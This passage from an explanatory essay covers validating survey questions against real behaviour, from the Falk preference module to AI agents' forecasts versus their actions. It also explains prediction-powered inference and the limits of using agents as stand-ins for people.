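They then tried every combination of the questions about each preference, looking for the one that best explained the students' choices without being too long. They settled on two questions per preference, in most cases a hypothetical version of the task and a self-rating. For trust, people say how much they would send in a hypothetical Trust Game and how far they agree that, unless convinced otherwise, they assume others have only the best intentions.

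The table shows how well the chosen questions predicted the real choices of the 409 students and of 80 others who took part in a trial run.

| Preference | Students used to select the questions | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Patience | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Trust | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Rewarding kindness | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Altruism | 0.42 | Not measured |
| Punishing unfairness | 0.37 | Not measured |

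The fall for trust is too large to be due to chance alone. Unlike the main group, the 80 students could have taken part in earlier experiments, which may have changed how they played. Anyone who saw only the first column would have greatly overestimated how well the trust questions work.

Falk and colleagues argue that a fair benchmark for survey questions is how well people's choices predict their own choices in the same task a week later. They measured this with 44 people and report figures between 0.35 and 0.67, but describe these as correlations in one place and squared correlations in another. The survey questions predicted choices better than earlier choices did for four of the six preferences if the figures are correlations, but worse for all six if they are squared correlations.

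Even on the favourable reading, a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in risk-taking, so the module is better for comparing large groups than for predicting what one person will do.

A validated questionnaire can also fail to predict behaviour in a new population. Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel (2020), in *Using survey questions to measure preferences*, repeated the validation with 123 people from a low-income neighbourhood of Nairobi, adjusting some of the tasks and questions. Hypothetical versions of the tasks still predicted real choices, with correlations of 0.40 for patience, 0.25 for risk-taking and 0.41 for altruism. The correlations for self-ratings were 0.06, −0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.35 to 0.41 for the same kinds of question in Bonn.

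Bauer and colleagues couldn't determine whether the cause was schooling, different interpretations of the questions, or a wish to give approved answers. Even a hypothetical task failed to predict discreditable behaviour. People's answers about whether they would give up money to reduce someone else's earnings correlated at only 0.05 with whether they did.

### What an equivalent for agents would need

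The journal version of *The Preference Survey Module* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2023) offers its method as a model for researchers designing their own questionnaires. A researcher could apply it to agents by collecting many questions about one preference, including forecasts, vignette choices, self-ratings and questions about AI agents in general, and then keeping the ones that best predict the agents' actions.

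The human results suggest that vignettes would be strong candidates for the survey questions. A researcher might show the payment agent a ledger and ask which command it would issue next. But she must use real tool calls, not more vignette choices, to select the questions.

A researcher also needs enough cases to select survey questions reliably. Falk and colleagues had 409 people, but a comparison of agents may include only a dozen models. If she tried 30 questions that were unrelated to behaviour or to each other, there would be about an even chance that at least one correlated above 0.57 with behaviour across 12 models. It would be safer to select questions for one model at a time, using a few hundred situations, and then test them on situations she had set aside.

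Some wording will need to change between models. When Falk and colleagues tried a shorter version of their questionnaire in 22 countries, some Muslim participants refused to answer a question about a "lottery" because Islam forbids gambling, so the researchers changed the word to "random draw". Similarly, a word like "fraud" might make one model refuse a question that another answers.

The researcher would have to validate the questions again whenever one of three things changed:

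- The model. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, matched questions predicted Claude Haiku 4.5's actions in separate conversations but failed for most other models. A new version of the same model is also a new population, much as Nairobi was after Bonn.
- The role. An instruction to be careful with money may change the agent's answers and its actions by different amounts.
- The task. Questions that predict refunds might not predict whether the agent checks invoices, even if both seem to involve honesty.

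Revalidating survey questions can take less work than selecting them in the first place, because a researcher only has to check whether the old relationship between answers and behaviour still holds. But even with 80 randomly chosen situations, each run once, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way if the agent acts in about 28% of them. She would notice if the survey had become badly wrong, but not if it had drifted by five points.

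### Correcting a survey with a small sample of actions

A company can survey the agent about thousands of situations, test its behaviour in a random sample of them, and use the test results to correct the survey results.

Suppose the average forecast is 10% across all the situations. In the sample that the company tests, the average forecast is 12%, but the agent acts 30% of the time. The forecasts there are 18 points too low, so the corrected estimate is

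10% + (30% − 12%) = 28%

The tests alone would have given an estimate of 30%. The corrected estimate is slightly lower because the sampled situations happened to have higher forecasts than usual, and the method assumes that agents also acted more often in them than usual.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method combines many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements, and its confidence intervals are valid no matter how poor the predictions are. If the payment agent forecast 0% for everything, the formula would give 0% + (30% − 0%) = 30%, the same as the result from the tests alone.

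A valid estimate can still be imprecise. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out that the simple correction can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the forecasts. If forecasts and actions have the same variance and correlate at 0.24, and the survey is very large, the corrected estimate would have 52% more variance than one based on the tests alone, because the correction adds more noise from the forecasts than it removes.

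The solution is to give the forecasts less weight when they are less informative. *PPI++* (2023) does this with an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = average action in the sample + λ × (average forecast overall − average forecast in the sample)

In the example, λ = 1 gives an estimate of 28% and λ = 0 gives 30%. When the survey is much larger than the tested sample, the best λ is the slope of the straight line that predicts actions from forecasts. If forecasts and actions have equal variance and correlate at 0.24, the slope is 0.24 and the estimate is about 29.5%.

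With the best λ and a very large survey, the variance is

variance of the estimate ≈ (variance of the actions / n) × (1 − r²)

where n is the number of tested situations and r is the correlation between forecasts and actions. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb: the survey reduces the number of tests needed by a share of about r². If r is 0.24, which was the average in Blandfort and Pawar's study when models saw the exact test items, the company saves about 6% of its tests and needs 94 instead of 100. If r is 0.7, it saves about half. No better straight-line correction is possible, although a curve can do better if actions don't rise steadily with forecasts.

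These savings depend on how many times the researcher runs each situation. If she runs each one many times, r is the correlation between forecasts and rates, but if she runs each only once, it is the correlation between forecasts and single yes-or-no outcomes. The second correlation is much lower because a single outcome is mostly luck. If the agent's true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points, forecasts that correlate at 0.7 with those rates would correlate at only about 0.23 with single outcomes, and would save about 5% of the tests. Forecasts that correlate at 0.24 with the rates would save less than 1%.

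Chen and colleagues also extend the rule to comparisons. If the researcher runs the same situations before and after changing a prompt, r becomes the correlation between changes in forecasts and changes in actions. This correlation can be higher or lower than the one between the forecasts and actions themselves, so the researcher needs a pilot study that measures changes before she can tell how many tests a survey would save.

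The method also fails if the tested situations aren't representative. Suppose the forecasts are accurate for half the situations, which are routine, and 40 points too low for the rest, which are risky. If the company tests only risky situations, it will add 40 points to the overall average when it should add 20. Using the survey to choose what to test next makes the sample unrepresentative, because the company deliberately picks situations with high forecasts. The company can keep a separate random sample for the correction, or give each situation a known chance of selection and adjust for it.

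The forecasts must also be independent of the tests used to correct them, so the researcher can't correct them with the situations she used to choose her question's wording. When Song and colleagues estimated relationships with house prices, they found that this kind of reuse made confidence intervals too narrow.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

A researcher who surveys agents to learn what people will do needs more than agreement between the agents' answers and their actions. The agents' actions also have to track people's actions, and moderate agreement on each isn't enough. If agent answers correlate with agent actions at r₁, and agent actions correlate with human actions at r₂, the correlation between agent answers and human actions can be anywhere in the range

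r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If the agents' answers correlate at 0.5 with the agents' actions, and those actions correlate at 0.5 with human actions, the correlation between the agents' answers and human actions can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1 (0.25 ± 0.75). The answers could predict human actions perfectly, not at all, or in the wrong direction, because the part of the agents' behaviour that they predict may not be the part that resembles human behaviour. Two correlations of 0.9 would guarantee at least 0.62, but few studies of agents report correlations that high. The researcher should compare the agents' answers with human actions directly. If they agree, it doesn't matter for her purpose whether the agents act as they say.

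Agents can also act on their stated beliefs more consistently than people do. In Li and Ji's data, people's belief in climate change correlated with their environmental action at only 0.11. In the simulated data, the correlation was 0.39 with a basic prompt and 0.75 with a prompt that told the model to reason from values and beliefs to behaviour. A researcher who relied on these simulations would overestimate how much changing people's beliefs changes their behaviour.

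Predicting individuals' answers is harder than predicting averages. Suppose people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average, and Ruth, the retired teacher, rates it at 85. A model that predicts 60 for everyone may look fairly accurate even though it uses no information about Ruth. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) therefore subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real answers and the models' predictions, then measured how well the remainders matched.

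Across four datasets, the squared correlation was only 1.8% to 10.8%. In all four, predicting the average answer for every person was more accurate than using the models' predictions, but this requires already having other people's answers to the same question.

Random answering isn't the main reason the figures are low. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable. The model's predictions accounted for 5.3%. Most of the stable variation was specific to individual questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The model captured about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%.

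In another dataset, more information about each person raised the squared correlation slightly, from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with full records of earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Training models on people's answers made the spread of the predictions more realistic in one of two datasets, but in both it made the models worse at predicting how a person differs from others on particular questions.

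*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, also found that detailed descriptions help. Agents with only demographic descriptions gave answers too close to the average, and agents with about 175 of a person's earlier answers varied more realistically. But both kinds of agent answered too many financial questions correctly, and the study compared their answers with people's answers, not with what people saved.

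Agents may still be useful for some questions about groups. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models simulate Korean shoppers who saw 12 promotions for instant noodles. Across the promotions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's simulated brand choices had a correlation of 0.957 with the human choices, but its simulated decisions about whether to buy any noodles at all had a correlation of −0.291. A noodle company could have used the model to guess which brand a promotion favours, but not which promotion brings in more buyers. The human data came from a survey about imaginary shopping trips, so the company would still have to check real sales.

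A researcher can also correct agents' answers with a small random sample of people, just as the company corrects its agent's forecasts. At present, the squared correlation is about 5%, so by the rule of thumb, a study that needs 1,000 people to estimate an average would still need about 950.
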